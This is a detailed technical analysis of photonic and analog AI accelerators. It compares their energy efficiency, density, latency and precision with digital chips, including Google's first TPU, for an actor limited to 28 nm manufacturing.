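The electronics used in these estimates are roughly what a 28 nm factory could make. The researchers name the process node for six of the converters and amplifiers they cite. Five were made at 28, 40 or 65 nm, and the sixth is a 4 nm DAC, one of two DACs used for the figure at ten billion samples per second.

A photonic core with 4-bit weight accuracy should be compared with a digital array of similar precision. A 28 nm digital array with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights needs about 0.16 picojoules per MAC, or 12.5 TOPS/W, by the component estimate used earlier. The best photonic bound is only a fifth higher, and the researchers say that exceeding even 10 TOPS/W requires matrices larger than 100 by 100 and weights that hold their values without power. At a billion samples per second, where a 100-by-100 bank fits into one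 ring's spectrum, their component values give only about 4 TOPS/W without heaters.

Crossbars lose most of their light. The circuit splits each beam across N outputs, and combining N beams in passive couplers loses another factor of N, so at N = 100 only a ten-thousandth of the light from one input reaches a given output. Total laser power grows as N^2.5 while the number of MACs grows as N², so a larger crossbar uses more laser energy per MAC. By the study's formula, the lasers for a 100-by-100 crossbar with phase-change weights would draw about 1,100 W of electrical power at ten billion samples per second.

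The mesh matters most to an actor limited to 28 nm because of its density, which is where 28 nm digital chips are furthest behind. At 10 TOPS/mm², it would be several times as dense as an Nvidia B200. But that requires a matrix of about 400 by 400 running at ten billion samples per second, and light in an N by N mesh can pass through as many as N + 1 tunable splitters in a row. The study cites a loss of 0.3 decibels, or about 7 percent, for a splitter that holds its setting without power. After 401 of them, only about a trillionth of the light would remain. With such splitters, the formula gives at most about 2 TOPS/W at any size, so the upper bounds for meshes seem to assume splitters with far lower loss.

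The researchers see more promise in using photonics for only part of the computation. A photonic core can finish a matrix-vector product in under a nanosecond. The first layer of an image network suits photonics because it applies small filters at many positions, so it needs few weights and reuses them heavily. They tested this with a photonic multiplier for the first layer and IBM's 14 nm phase-change chip for later ones, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy compared with digital hardware. Low latency is useful for control and signal processing, but it does not reduce the energy needed to run a large model.

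### The best case for photonics

Demirkiran, Eris and colleagues (2021), in *An Electro-Photonic System for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks*, compared complete systems, including on-chip and external memory. Their accelerator, ADEPT, has a 128-by-128 Mach-Zehnder mesh on a 90 nm photonic chip. It processes ten billion vectors per second, for a peak of 328 TOPS. A separate electronic chip holds 400 megabytes of SRAM and the digital units for nonlinear functions. The researchers designed these circuits for a 22 nm process and took their converter figures from published 28 nm designs, so ADEPT is fairly close to what a 28 nm factory could support.

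The digital accelerator used for comparison has ten 128-by-128 systolic arrays that run at 1 GHz and take turns, which gives it the same peak speed as the photonic system. Both use the same node, memory and software optimisations. Both systems are simulated, although the researchers also fabricated and tested the individual photonic devices.

| Network | Inputs per batch | ADEPT | Digital system | Stated efficiency gain |
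|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 58 | 22.5 W | 109.8 W | 4.89 times |
| BERT-large (text) | 88 | 18.1 W | 61.7 W | 3.24 times |
| RNN-T (speech) | 50 | 7.8 W | 74.0 W | 9.06 times |

The average gain is 5.73, and Demirkiran's doctoral thesis, *Building next-generation deep learning hardware using photonic computing* (2024), repeats this figure. The speeds and powers listed in the original study imply gains of 4.6, 4.2 and 5.6, or 4.8 on average, so the ratios are approximate. For the matrix multiplications alone, the photonic core was up to 9.9 times as efficient. Counting the rest of the system reduced the advantage because optical devices used only 10 to 35 percent of ADEPT's power. Converters used roughly a quarter to a third, and the links between the photonic and electronic chips used about a fifth.

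ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion MACs per image, which puts both systems on the scale used for other chips:

ADEPT: 22.5 W ÷ (35,698 images per second × 4.1 billion) = 0.15 pJ per MAC, or 13 TOPS/W
Digital: 109.8 W ÷ (37,577 images per second × 4.1 billion) = 0.71 pJ per MAC, or 2.8 TOPS/W

The digital result agrees well with the 2 to 3 TOPS/W expected of a complete 28 nm chip on dense 8-bit work. But the digital system uses about two-thirds of its power to pass data between neighbouring units of the array, and digital in-memory computing avoids most of that. If a 28 nm in-memory array at 0.267 picojoules replaced the systolic arrays, with everything else unchanged, the digital system would need about 0.31 picojoules per MAC, and ADEPT's lead would shrink to a factor of two. If half the weights were also zero and half the input bits did not change, the digital figure would fall to about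 0.11 picojoules, below ADEPT's. These figures are rough because the in-memory estimate leaves out clocking and most wiring, but they show how much the result depends on which digital design ADEPT is compared with.

Demirkiran and colleagues also report that ADEPT is at least 6.8 times as efficient as existing electronic accelerators. That figure comes from a comparison with a 65 nm chip, so a large part of the advantage may come from the difference in process node rather than from photonics.

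ADEPT is slightly larger than the digital system, at 706 mm² compared with 681, and runs ResNet-50 slightly more slowly, so it does about 8 percent less work per square millimetre. SRAM takes up more than 80 percent of the area in both systems, and a 28 nm version would need more area for the same amount of SRAM. ADEPT reserves 300 megabytes for weights, enough for all three test networks. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need 23 times as much, so the chip would have to fetch weights from DRAM.

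### Why ADEPT looks better than the IBM and Heidelberg mesh

Both studies model Mach-Zehnder meshes with converters mostly from 28 nm or older processes. ADEPT also includes memory, which should lower its efficiency, yet its 13 TOPS/W is higher than the IBM and Heidelberg upper bound of 10 TOPS/W. ADEPT's assumptions about individual parts are much more favourable.

| Assumption | IBM and Heidelberg mesh | ADEPT |
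|---|---|---|
| Loss per interferometer | 0.23–0.30 decibels | 0.04 decibels |
| Power to hold a weight | 25 mW with a heater, none with phase-change material | under 0.5 mW |
| Laser efficiency | 9 percent | 20 percent |
| DAC energy per level | 16 fJ | 1.1 fJ |
| ADC energy per level | 50 fJ | 5.7 fJ |

Optical loss matters most. Light crosses 257 interferometers in ADEPT, and about 9 percent of it survives at a loss of 0.04 decibels each, whereas only about one part in 800,000 would survive at 0.23 decibels. ADEPT uses coherent light, in which all the waves keep in step, and this avoids the N-fold loss that the IBM and Heidelberg design incurs by splitting each beam. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues left out coherent meshes because they need more complicated readout circuits.

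The low power ADEPT needs to hold its weights is just as important. Its optical parts draw less than 8 W when it runs ResNet-50, so holding each of its 16,384 weights takes less than 0.5 mW. Holding them with heaters that draw 2 mW each would add 33 W, more than the whole system draws. Heaters that draw 25 mW each, as the IBM and Heidelberg researchers assume for a mesh, would add about 410 W.

Demirkiran and colleagues avoid heaters by using tiny mechanical parts to steer the light. Their low loss figure comes from a published device of this kind, but their switching time, about 10 nanoseconds to change a weight, comes from a review of silicon optical switches. *Lightening-Transformer* lists a mechanical phase shifter that needs 2 microseconds and loses 0.33 decibels. At that speed, a core that used each set of weights for 1,000 vectors would compute for 100 nanoseconds and then wait for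 2,000, so it would be idle about 95 percent of the time. ADEPT's result therefore requires a single device with very low loss, almost no holding power and fast switching.

The DAC figure is also optimistic. The researchers started with a 14-bit converter that draws 177 milliwatts and assumed that each bit removed would halve its power, which gave 11 milliwatts at 10 bits. But a real 10-bit converter includes clock and output circuits, whose power does not halve with each bit removed.

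### Benchmarks from Texas and Arizona

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University compared three kinds of photonic core under the same assumptions. They used the simulator from *SimPhony* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which accounts for lasers, modulators, converters and four levels of memory. It also arranges the parts in a realistic layout, because summing their areas underestimated the size of one circuit by 72 percent.

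The simulated chip ran at 5 GHz and had eight 8-by-8 cores with 12 wavelengths and 8-bit precision. One task multiplied four vectors by a fixed 512-by-1,024 matrix. The other task had the same number of MACs but came from an attention layer. The mesh could not run it because both matrices in that layer change with the input.

A time-multiplexed crossbar did best. It rivalled Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm GPU, on energy efficiency and density combined, and it was more energy-efficient than the B200. This design has little in common with the crossbar that came last in the IBM and Heidelberg study, because it holds no weights. Fast modulators encode both matrices again at each step, which removes the holding term from the formula but adds a conversion for every weight. The chip partly offsets these extra conversions by sending each encoded value to several multipliers at once.

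Microring banks and meshes fared worse because of conversion, data movement and weight setting. Larger cores and more wavelengths improved efficiency, but each increase in clock speed helped less than the last. DACs and modulators used more energy than lasers or data movement in every comparison.

This is the most favourable recent benchmark for photonics, but nobody has tested it against a complete chip. Yin and colleagues used measured parameters for individual components, but they checked their simulator against earlier simulations because no multi-core photonic system existed to measure. The comparison uses peak ratings for the GPUs, which favours them because a GPU seldom reaches its peak on a task with only four vectors.

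The winning design also depends on newer electronics. It is based on *Lightening-Transformer*, which uses 14 and 16 nm converters, models its SRAM at 14 nm and assumes high-bandwidth memory that supplies more than a terabyte per second. A 28 nm factory could make none of these. Even so, the design's own power figures are modest. The larger version performs 138 trillion MACs per second and draws 96 W at 8 bits:

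276 TOPS ÷ 96 W = 2.9 TOPS/W

That is a peak figure, about equal to a good complete digital chip at 28 nm and below the B200's 4.5 TOPS/W. At 4 bits, the same chip draws 28 W and reaches 9.9 TOPS/W, so the claim that photonics already beats the B200 in energy efficiency depends heavily on the simulation's settings. The chip's density of 2.5 TOPS/mm² is close to the B200's, but DACs and memory fill about half of its area, and both would grow at 28 nm.

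*Lightening-Transformer* also shows how much energy the terms of the formula account for in other designs. In its simulations, holding the weights took more than 40 percent of a microring bank's energy on an attention task. In a mesh, the lasers took more than 75 percent because so much light was lost. *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerators* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that in designs with heaters, the heaters usually account for most of the power used for modulation.

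Converting between analog and digital signals is still a problem in newer designs. It remains a major bottleneck in *LightMat-HP* (2026), a complete photonic-electronic system for matrix multiplication, where the laser draws 20 W of a total of about 170 W. The ADC uses the most energy in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a photonic design for image recognition. Even *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, which argues for photonics for its throughput, says digital chips use the least energy per operation.

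### What happens if the optics improve

Better lasers, modulators and converters would lower most terms of the formula, but memory would then be the largest term. Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2024), using Albireo, a proposed photonic accelerator whose designers had not counted the energy of DRAM. According to *PhotoFourier* (2022), Albireo's electronics were modelled with a 7 nm library, so it is not a 28 nm design either.

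DRAM used only a small share of Albireo's energy under cautious assumptions about future optical parts, but 75 percent under ambitious ones. Processing inputs in batches and keeping intermediate results on the chip cut the total by two-thirds, but a digital chip can do both. Sharing each converted value among more optical parts reduced the accelerator's own energy by 31 percent. The researchers also found that Albireo would run some networks far more slowly than its designers had reported, because fully connected layers and some convolutions left much of the optical hardware idle.

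## What have working photonic processors measured?

The photonic accelerators compared above exist mainly as simulations. Few complete photonic processors have run real programs, and their published results show no energy advantage over digital chips. The best-documented one, from Lightmatter, delivers about 0.8 TOPS/W with 12 nm control electronics, roughly a third of the efficiency of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip. Efficiencies in the hundreds of TOPS/W are still projections. Working photonic chips take very little time to turn an input vector into a result, but few AI tasks depend on such low latency.

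### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor consists of six chips in one package. Four are tensor cores, each with a 128-by-128 array and its analog circuits on 14 by 24.96 mm of silicon, as Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. The other two hold the digital control circuits. These use a 12 nm process, according to Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, a review by staff of the rival firm Lightelligence. The package performs 65.5 trillion operations per second and draws 78 W of electrical and 1.6 W of optical power:

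65.5 TOPS ÷ (78 W + 1.6 W) = 0.82 TOPS/W
65.5 TOPS ÷ (4 × 14 mm × 24.96 mm) = 0.047 TOPS/mm²

The first efficiency figure may be slightly too high. If the 78 W excludes the electricity for the lasers, and the lasers turn 9 percent of it into light, as the IBM and Heidelberg study assumed, they would add about 18 W and lower the efficiency to 0.68 TOPS/W. Neither the 78 W nor the TPU's 40 W includes the host computer. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* shows servers with up to eight photonic processors and two ordinary Intel processors.

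Lightmatter's processor and the TPU happen to have the same number of multiplying cells, 65,536. The TPU runs its cells at 700 MHz, while Lightmatter's speed corresponds to 500 MHz:

65,536 MACs × 2 operations × 0.5 billion ticks per second = 65.5 TOPS

The 65.5 TOPS figure is a peak that assumes every cell is busy, so real networks may run more slowly. The TPU has a 40 percent higher peak, draws half the power and takes up at most a quarter of the area.

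The two chips use different number formats, which complicates the comparison. Lightmatter counts 16-bit operations in a format where a block of numbers shares one exponent. With 16-bit operands, the TPU would slow to 23 TOPS, or about 0.6 TOPS/W. Lightmatter's chip would then do more operations per joule, but they are probably less accurate than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic because its ADCs can lose the smallest digits of each sum. Even at 16 bits, the TPU would have higher throughput per unit of chip area, at 0.07 TOPS/mm² or more.

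Light also performs fewer of the operations in this processor than in the photonic cores modelled earlier. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues note that it distributes the inputs across the array, while electronics apply the weights and add the products. The result is therefore weak evidence about fully optical multiplication, but it does show how much space a working system needs. Each weight takes up about 21,000 square micrometres of tensor core, including its share of the modulators and analog circuits. The IBM and Heidelberg researchers allowed 900 square micrometres for a microring alone. Some of the overhead arises because photonic parts are very sensitive to temperature. Lightmatter says that dedicated circuits stabilise each of the roughly one million photonic elements.

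The main achievement of Lightmatter's processor is that it can run a range of networks, including ResNet for images, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that it reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on one image task, without retraining. But matching the peak speed of one Nvidia B200 would take 69 of these packages, and the B200 is about five times as energy-efficient and 60 times as dense. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between chips.

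### PACE, with 28 nm electronics

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, is closer to what an actor limited to 28 nm could build. It joins a photonic chip with more than 16,000 components to a 28 nm control chip. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports clock speeds of up to 1 GHz and a latency as low as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. In a company article with the same title, Lightelligence (2026) quotes a reviewer who praised the team for measuring all its data on the full system rather than extrapolating from small demonstrations, which is common in the field.

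PACE's main demonstration was solving an Ising problem, a type of optimisation problem, rather than running a neural network. The task is to find the best combination of many two-way choices that affect one another, such as how to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. PACE represents the current choices as 64 beams of light, each on or off. The beams pass through a 64-by-64 array of optical weights, and detectors add up the light for each output. The electronics compare each sum with a threshold to produce the 64 choices for the next round. Some randomness helps the search escape from poor solutions, so PACE adjusts its noise by tuning the laser and the amplifiers.

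With a new vector on every tick, the array's peak speed is

4,096 MACs × 2 operations × 1 billion ticks per second = 8.2 TOPS

PACE reaches only 2.7 TOPS in a search where each round has to wait 3 nanoseconds for the previous one. Its inputs are also single bits, so processing 8-bit inputs one bit at a time would take eight passes and reduce its peak to about 1 TOPS, compared with 92 for the TPU. Lightelligence describes PACE's energy efficiency as "comparable to EIC" (electronic integrated circuits).

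PACE is the closest to a direct test of Yichen Shen's claim that photonics can make 28 nm electronics perform like 7 nm electronics. Its speed does not support the claim, because even a digital chip from the same node has a much higher peak speed. Its latency gives the claim some support for small problems that need many rounds, depending on which digital chip it is compared with.

In March 2025 Lightelligence released a successor, PACE 2, also called Tianshu. Lightelligence's product page, *PACE® 2*, lists a 128-by-128 optical matrix, more than 40,000 photonic devices and a 1 GHz clock. The optical part takes 4-bit inputs and peaks at 32 TOPS. The card also has a digital tensor unit with the same peak speed, which accepts 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so half of the card's peak performance comes from ordinary electronics. The page omits the power consumption and the process node of the electronics,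 so it does not show which half is more efficient. The company says that PACE 2 has run complex commercial models and had lower latency than GPUs in specific algorithms.

### The all-optical processor from Heidelberg

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that uses light to both multiply and add. The chip is a crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs. Each input has its own wavelength, and small electrically controlled absorbers set the inputs and the weights. A commercial board supplies fast converters and digital control, and the system fits in a standard equipment rack.

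Meyer and colleagues give a projected power of 2.5 W for continuous operation at a billion vectors per second:

27 MACs × 2 operations × 1 billion vectors per second ÷ 2.5 W = 0.022 TOPS/W

The photonic chip is about a hundredth as efficient as the TPU, and its converters and amplifiers use most of the energy. In its fastest mode, the chip's outputs had an average error of about 19 percent. Averaging four measurements reduced this to 11 percent but cut the speed to a quarter, which would lower the efficiency to about 0.005 TOPS/W. In this slower mode, the chip recognised 98.1 percent of handwritten digits in a standard test. On a harder test with photographs of ten kinds of object, it classified 72 percent of 400 images correctly.

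With so few cells, the chip also has to change its weights constantly. The network for the photographs has about 212,000 weights in the layers that ran on the chip, so it needs at least 7,800 settings of the crossbar. Each setting takes 62 milliseconds, so one pass through the network takes about eight minutes, although a single pass can process many images. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the control electronics rather than the optical devices, so a better controller could shorten it considerably.

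A larger crossbar would also be more efficient. Meyer and colleagues suggest a 32-by-32 version that would reach 8.2 TOPS by processing four vectors at once on different wavelengths. It would need about 21 times as many converter channels as the present chip. If its power grew in proportion, it would draw about 53 W and reach 0.15 TOPS/W, still far below the TPU. Improving on that would require more efficient converters as well as a larger array.

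### The claim of more than 1,000 TOPS

*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the highest recent claim, with a throughput of 1,000 to 6,000 TOPS and an efficiency of 330 TOPS/W, more than 70 times that of a B200. Neither figure was measured on a complete processor in operation.

A homodyne processor splits a laser beam in two and encodes an input in one half and a weight in the other. The two halves interfere on a pair of photodetectors, and the difference between the detectors' currents is proportional to the product. The detectors accumulate these products over time, so one cell computes a sum of 784 products in 784 ticks. In a grid of these cells, each row can share one modulator and each column can share another, so a 256-by-256 grid needs 512 modulators instead of 65,536. The grid needs an ADC reading only at the end of each sum.

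The modulators are made of thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that changes its optical properties very quickly when a voltage is applied. They sit on one chip and the computing grid on another. Zhou and colleagues measured up to 7 bits of accuracy on 8 by 8 parallel channels at 120 billion values per second. On 256 by 100 channels they report 6 bits of statistical accuracy at 20 to 128 billion. The lower end of the throughput range follows from multiplying the number of cells by the clock rate:

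256 × 100 MACs × 2 operations × 20 billion ticks per second = 1,024 TOPS

But the system has only 64 modulators, and supplying every row and column of that grid with its own data would take 356. The largest square grid that 64 modulators can drive independently is 32 by 32, which gives 41 TOPS at the same clock rate. The 8-by-8 measurement corresponds to about 15 TOPS. Hamerly (2026), a co-founder of the start-up Opticore and one of Zhou's co-authors, called the 1,000 TOPS a "total potential throughput" in a July 2026 talk, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*.

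The group's earlier estimate suggests how it arrived at the efficiency figure. In *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation*, Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a single homodyne unit at 128 billion values per second. Laboratory signal generators produced the data, which the researchers corrected in advance for distortions in the signal path. They projected that a full system would use 520 milliwatts and achieve 3 TOPS/W, which they call similar to a GPU's efficiency. Nearly all of that power would go to the DACs, at an assumed 1 picojoule per conversion.

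Even the 3 TOPS/W depends on the unit multiplying complex numbers and on counting each complex MAC as 12 operations. An ordinary MAC counts as two operations and needs two conversions, so a single unit would achieve only 1 TOPS/W. The researchers expected a 100-by-100 grid to raise their figure to about 250 TOPS/W, because many cells would share each conversion.

By the same reasoning, 330 TOPS/W is hard to reach even with the larger grid. It allows 6.1 femtojoules per ordinary MAC for the entire system. With conversions at 1 picojoule, the input conversions alone use

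1 pJ ÷ 256 + 1 pJ ÷ 256 = 7.8 fJ per MAC on a 256-by-256 grid
1 pJ ÷ 256 + 1 pJ ÷ 100 = 13.9 fJ per MAC on a 256-by-100 grid

The second result limits the efficiency to 144 TOPS/W before counting the energy used by lasers, ADCs or memory. The 330 TOPS/W figure therefore requires either conversions that use less energy than the earlier estimate assumed or a different way of counting operations. A 28 nm factory would also have to make converters this fast and efficient.

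Memory is a further obstacle. At 20 billion ticks per second, the 256 rows would need 5.1 terabytes of 8-bit weights per second, slightly more than the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H200. On-chip memory could supply part of this, but reading it takes energy too. Sharing the conversions also requires many input vectors at once. When a language model generates text for one user, there is only one vector, so 99 of the 100 columns are unused.

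The compute density looks more promising. Each cell covers less than 0.0064 mm², so a full 256-by-256 grid at the lower clock rate would exceed 6 TOPS/mm², more than twice the B200's density. However, this macro figure excludes the converters, the memory and the modulators, whose electrodes were 1.5 centimetres long in the earlier device.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, and report that the model generated accurate tokens. Hamerly describes this as a benchmark of accuracy. Neither gives tokens per second or energy per token, which would show how the system compares with a digital chip.

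### Complete processors beside the first TPU

The table omits the homodyne system because its main results are not for a complete processor. All speeds are peak speeds, and operations in different rows are not equivalent because their operands differ so much.

| Processor | Electronics | Multiplying cells | Operands | Peak speed | Power | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 28 nm | 65,536 | 8-bit integers | 92 TOPS | 40 W, measured | 2.3 |
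| Lightmatter | 12 nm control chips | 65,536 | 16-bit, shared exponents | 65.5 TOPS | 79.6 W, including light | 0.82 |
| PACE | 28 nm control chip | 4,096 | 1-bit inputs | 8.2 TOPS | – | – |
| PACE 2, optical part | – | 16,384 | 4-bit inputs | 32 TOPS | – | – |
| Heidelberg | Commercial converter board | 27 | Analog, 11–19 percent error | 0.054 TOPS | 2.5 W, projected | 0.022 |

The TPU is the fastest and most efficient chip in the table, although Google designed it about a decade before the others appeared in print. Lightmatter's chip comes closest, but it uses newer control electronics. *LightIN*, a smaller programmable photonic research processor with a 4-by-4 mesh, uses 1.875 picojoules per MAC, about twice as much as the complete TPU.

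### Where photonic chips are faster

A chip with high throughput can still take a long time to produce each result. The first TPU accepts a new vector every 1.4 nanoseconds, but data moves through its 256-by-256 array one cell per clock cycle, so the last output for a vector appears after about 511 cycles, or 730 nanoseconds. In the comparison by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, IBM's phase-change chip takes 127 nanoseconds for a matrix of about the same size, and Lightmatter's processor takes 1 to 10 nanoseconds for a 128-by-128 matrix, depending on its ADC.

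Light crosses a photonic array almost immediately, and all the products are added at the same time. Meyer and colleagues point out that a photonic array also avoids charging long wires, which slows large electronic arrays. On PACE 2, the optical part takes 0.2 nanoseconds, a fifth of a clock cycle. The full cycle on the original PACE takes 3 nanoseconds, so most of the remaining delay probably comes from the electronics. Homodyne processors lose some of this speed because they receive a vector's numbers one after another. At 128 billion values per second, a sum of 784 products takes 6.1 nanoseconds, and the time increases in proportion to the number of products.

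Low latency matters most when each step needs the result of the one before, as in the optimisation problems that PACE solves. Liu and colleagues say that PACE solves them about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé reports a 500-fold advantage and a solution time of 5 nanoseconds. That is less than two of PACE's 3-nanosecond cycles, so it is more likely the time for a single step than for a complete search.

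A GPU is also a weak baseline here, because its designers optimised it for throughput on large batches. *Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines* reports a result for a better baseline, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a digital chip that users can reconfigure for a task. The FPGA ran a similar algorithm with 100 variables at 63 nanoseconds per step. PACE is 21 times faster, but its matrix is less than half the size.

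A custom digital chip could narrow the gap further. With one-bit inputs, the circuit only has to add the weights whose inputs are on, without multiplying, and a tree with six levels of adders can do that for 64 inputs. The TPU completes an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition in each 1.4-nanosecond clock cycle, so a dedicated 28 nm circuit could plausibly finish a step in a few nanoseconds, about as fast as PACE. Photonics should have a clearer advantage with larger matrices, which require more adders and longer wires in a digital circuit.

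Liu and colleagues mention two other tasks with tight time limits, processing wideband microwave signals and interpreting images in self-driving vehicles. Lightelligence also advertises PACE 2 for high-frequency trading. Meyer and colleagues consider recurrent neural networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, the best fit. In all these cases, the weights should ideally fit in the optical array, because loading new ones can take far longer than the calculation. On the Heidelberg chip, one reload takes as long as processing 62 million input vectors.

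Large language models also work in sequence, but most of that time goes to reading from memory. For a single user, two of the simulated 28 nm chips with bonded DRAM described earlier would need 8.5 milliseconds per token to read 7 billion 8-bit weights at their combined 820 gigabytes per second. If the model performs 200 matrix multiplications in a row, and each adds the TPU's full delay of 0.73 microseconds, the delays total about 0.15 milliseconds, so photonic arrays with no delay would make the model less than 2 percent faster.

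## How precise is each kind of chip, and what does precision cost?

Much of the energy that analog and photonic chips save comes from computing sums inexactly. Today's analog memories store a weight about as accurately as a 4-bit number would. In simulations at that precision, the larger language models lose only two to four points on multiple-choice tests if they are first adapted to the hardware. But digital chips can also run 4-bit models with similar losses, and doing so takes much less energy than running 8-bit models. Training needs more precision than inference, and evidence from analog or photonic hardware is limited to small tasks.

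### Where the errors come from

A digital chip also loses some accuracy when an engineer rounds a model's numbers to 8 or 4 bits. But every copy of the chip then gives the same answer every time, because its circuits read a slightly noisy 1 as a 1. The chip keeps the running total in a register wide enough to hold the exact sum, such as the 32-bit registers in Google's first TPU. An engineer can therefore measure the lost accuracy on any computer before anyone makes the chip.

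In an analog chip, errors enter at three points, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) explain in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. The DAC rounds each input and clips any that exceed its range. The memory cells' conductances differ from their intended values. The ADC then rounds the sum. A large matrix spans several arrays, and each array's ADC rounds its part of the sum before digital adders combine the parts. A digital chip can add the parts first and round once, so analog hardware loses more precision at the same bit width, according to Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022) in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*.

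Programming a cell leaves a fixed error in its weight, every read adds fresh noise, and the cell's conductance drifts over time. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula for the programming error, fitted to measurements of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. For a weight half as large as the largest in its column, the typical error is about 5 percent of that largest weight. For a weight a tenth as large as the largest, the typical error is 3 percent of the largest, or nearly a third of the weight's own value.

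Analog SRAM arrays avoid programming error and drift because they store weights as ordinary bits. Their errors come from the converters and from small mismatches between capacitors. In photonic chips, the main sources of error are detector and amplifier noise, limited converter resolution, and temperature changes.

### From noise to equivalent bits

Rounding is also an error, so engineers can express noise as the number of bits that would cause an equally large one. Rounding to evenly spaced levels gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of one step divided by √12. Karfakis and Gupta turn this around:

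equivalent bits = log₂(2 × largest weight ÷ (√12 × typical error))

A typical error of 3 percent of the largest weight therefore corresponds to

log₂(2 ÷ (3.46 × 0.03)) = 4.3 bits

and halving the error adds one bit. In their simulated resistive memory, a weight is worth 5.2 bits one second after programming, 4.1 after a day and 4.0 after five days. Phase-change memory falls from 4.6 bits to 4.2 over the same five days, even after a correction for average drift.

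Narayanan and colleagues programmed the cells of the 3D-NAND macro from IBM and Micron to 16 levels, so even perfect cells would have given only 4 bits. The chip's outputs differed from the correct ones by 4.1 percent of the largest output. The formula above does not apply directly because this error is in the sums, not the weights. The researchers instead calculated the error of a digital chip with the same 8-bit inputs and either 3-bit or 4-bit weights. The measured error lay between the two and was similar across all 48 layers of memory. At the fast setting where the macro is most efficient, the error was as large as with 3-bit weights. Slower measurements were more accurate but used more energy.

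How much this matters depends on the task. The researchers loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights onto the chip, which did the matrix multiplications while software did the rest. With ten image categories, accuracy fell from 96.39 to 95.96 percent. With a hundred categories, it fell from 79.80 to 76.57 percent, a loss more than seven times as large.

### The cost of each extra bit

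A digital multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the bit width. A converter's energy grows faster once thermal noise limits its precision. Each extra bit halves the voltage between neighbouring levels, so the noise has to halve as well. Thermal noise on a capacitor falls only with the square root of its capacitance, so each extra bit takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy.

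Most converters of 8 bits or fewer are not yet at that limit. In the KU Leuven model, thermal noise dominates only above about 10 bits. Basumallik and colleagues assume that converter power doubles with each additional bit. The table compares these rules with the 28 nm digital estimates given earlier.

| | 4 bits | 8 bits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital multiplier | 45 fJ | 209 fJ | 4.6 times |
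| Complete MAC in a digital in-memory array | 74 fJ | 267 fJ | 3.6 times |
| ADC in the KU Leuven model | 324 fJ | 701 fJ | 2.2 times |
| ADC whose power doubles with each bit | – | – | 16 times |
| ADC limited by thermal noise | – | – | 256 times |

The converter rows understate the cost of exact analog arithmetic, because an output needs more bits than the numbers that go into it. A sum of n products needs about

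weight bits + input bits + log₂ n − 1

The full sum of 128 products takes 14 bits with 4-bit operands and 22 bits with 8-bit operands. The eight extra bits would multiply the energy of a noise-limited converter by 4⁸, or about 65,000. By the KU Leuven formula, one 22-bit conversion would take 14 microjoules, some 400,000 times the energy of doing all 128 MACs digitally. Analog designers therefore use ADCs that discard most of the low-order bits.

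Similar rules apply to photonic chips. If amplifier noise dominates, each extra bit takes twice as much light, and if the random arrival of photons dominates, it takes four times as much. Lightmatter acknowledges that the energy photonic computing needs rises exponentially with precision, and in some cases faster. Repeating a measurement is no more efficient than using more light. The Heidelberg photonic processor had to measure everything four times to cut its error from 19 percent to 11 percent, a gain of a little less than one bit.

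### Slicing, calibration and shared scales

Some SRAM macros get higher precision from low-precision hardware by slicing 8-bit numbers into 4-bit halves. Each sum of 128 products then needs 14 bits instead of 22, but the chip performs four multiplications and four conversions instead of one of each. Slicing also does little to reduce noise in the most significant slices. When the chip recombines the results, it multiplies the product of the two upper halves, including any error, by 256.

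Calibration means measuring each chip's errors and correcting for them, for example by adjusting the scale and offset of every output. It removes constant errors but not random ones, as *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) points out. Fine calibration also takes up chip area, because giving every column its own ADC range requires reference circuits about as large as the ADC itself. Many chips therefore use one range for a whole array, and a few columns with large outputs then leave the others with only a few usable levels.

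Lightmatter's adaptive block floating point (ABFP) handles uneven ranges by giving each short block of numbers its own scale. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04. The chip divides them by the largest, 0.04, and computes with 0.5, −0.25 and 1. It scales the inputs the same way, and after the ADC, digital circuits multiply the result by both scales. The chip scales the weights only once, but it has to find a new scale for every block of inputs, and it needs extra memory and multipliers for the scales.

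ABFP also amplifies the signal before it reaches the ADC, so that the ADC captures more useful bits. An 8-bit ADC reading a 22-bit sum would normally keep the top eight bits, but positive and negative products partly cancel, so the sum is seldom large enough to use the highest ones. Amplifying the signal eightfold drops the top three bits and captures three lower ones instead. This takes some extra energy, and an occasional large sum exceeds the ADC's range.

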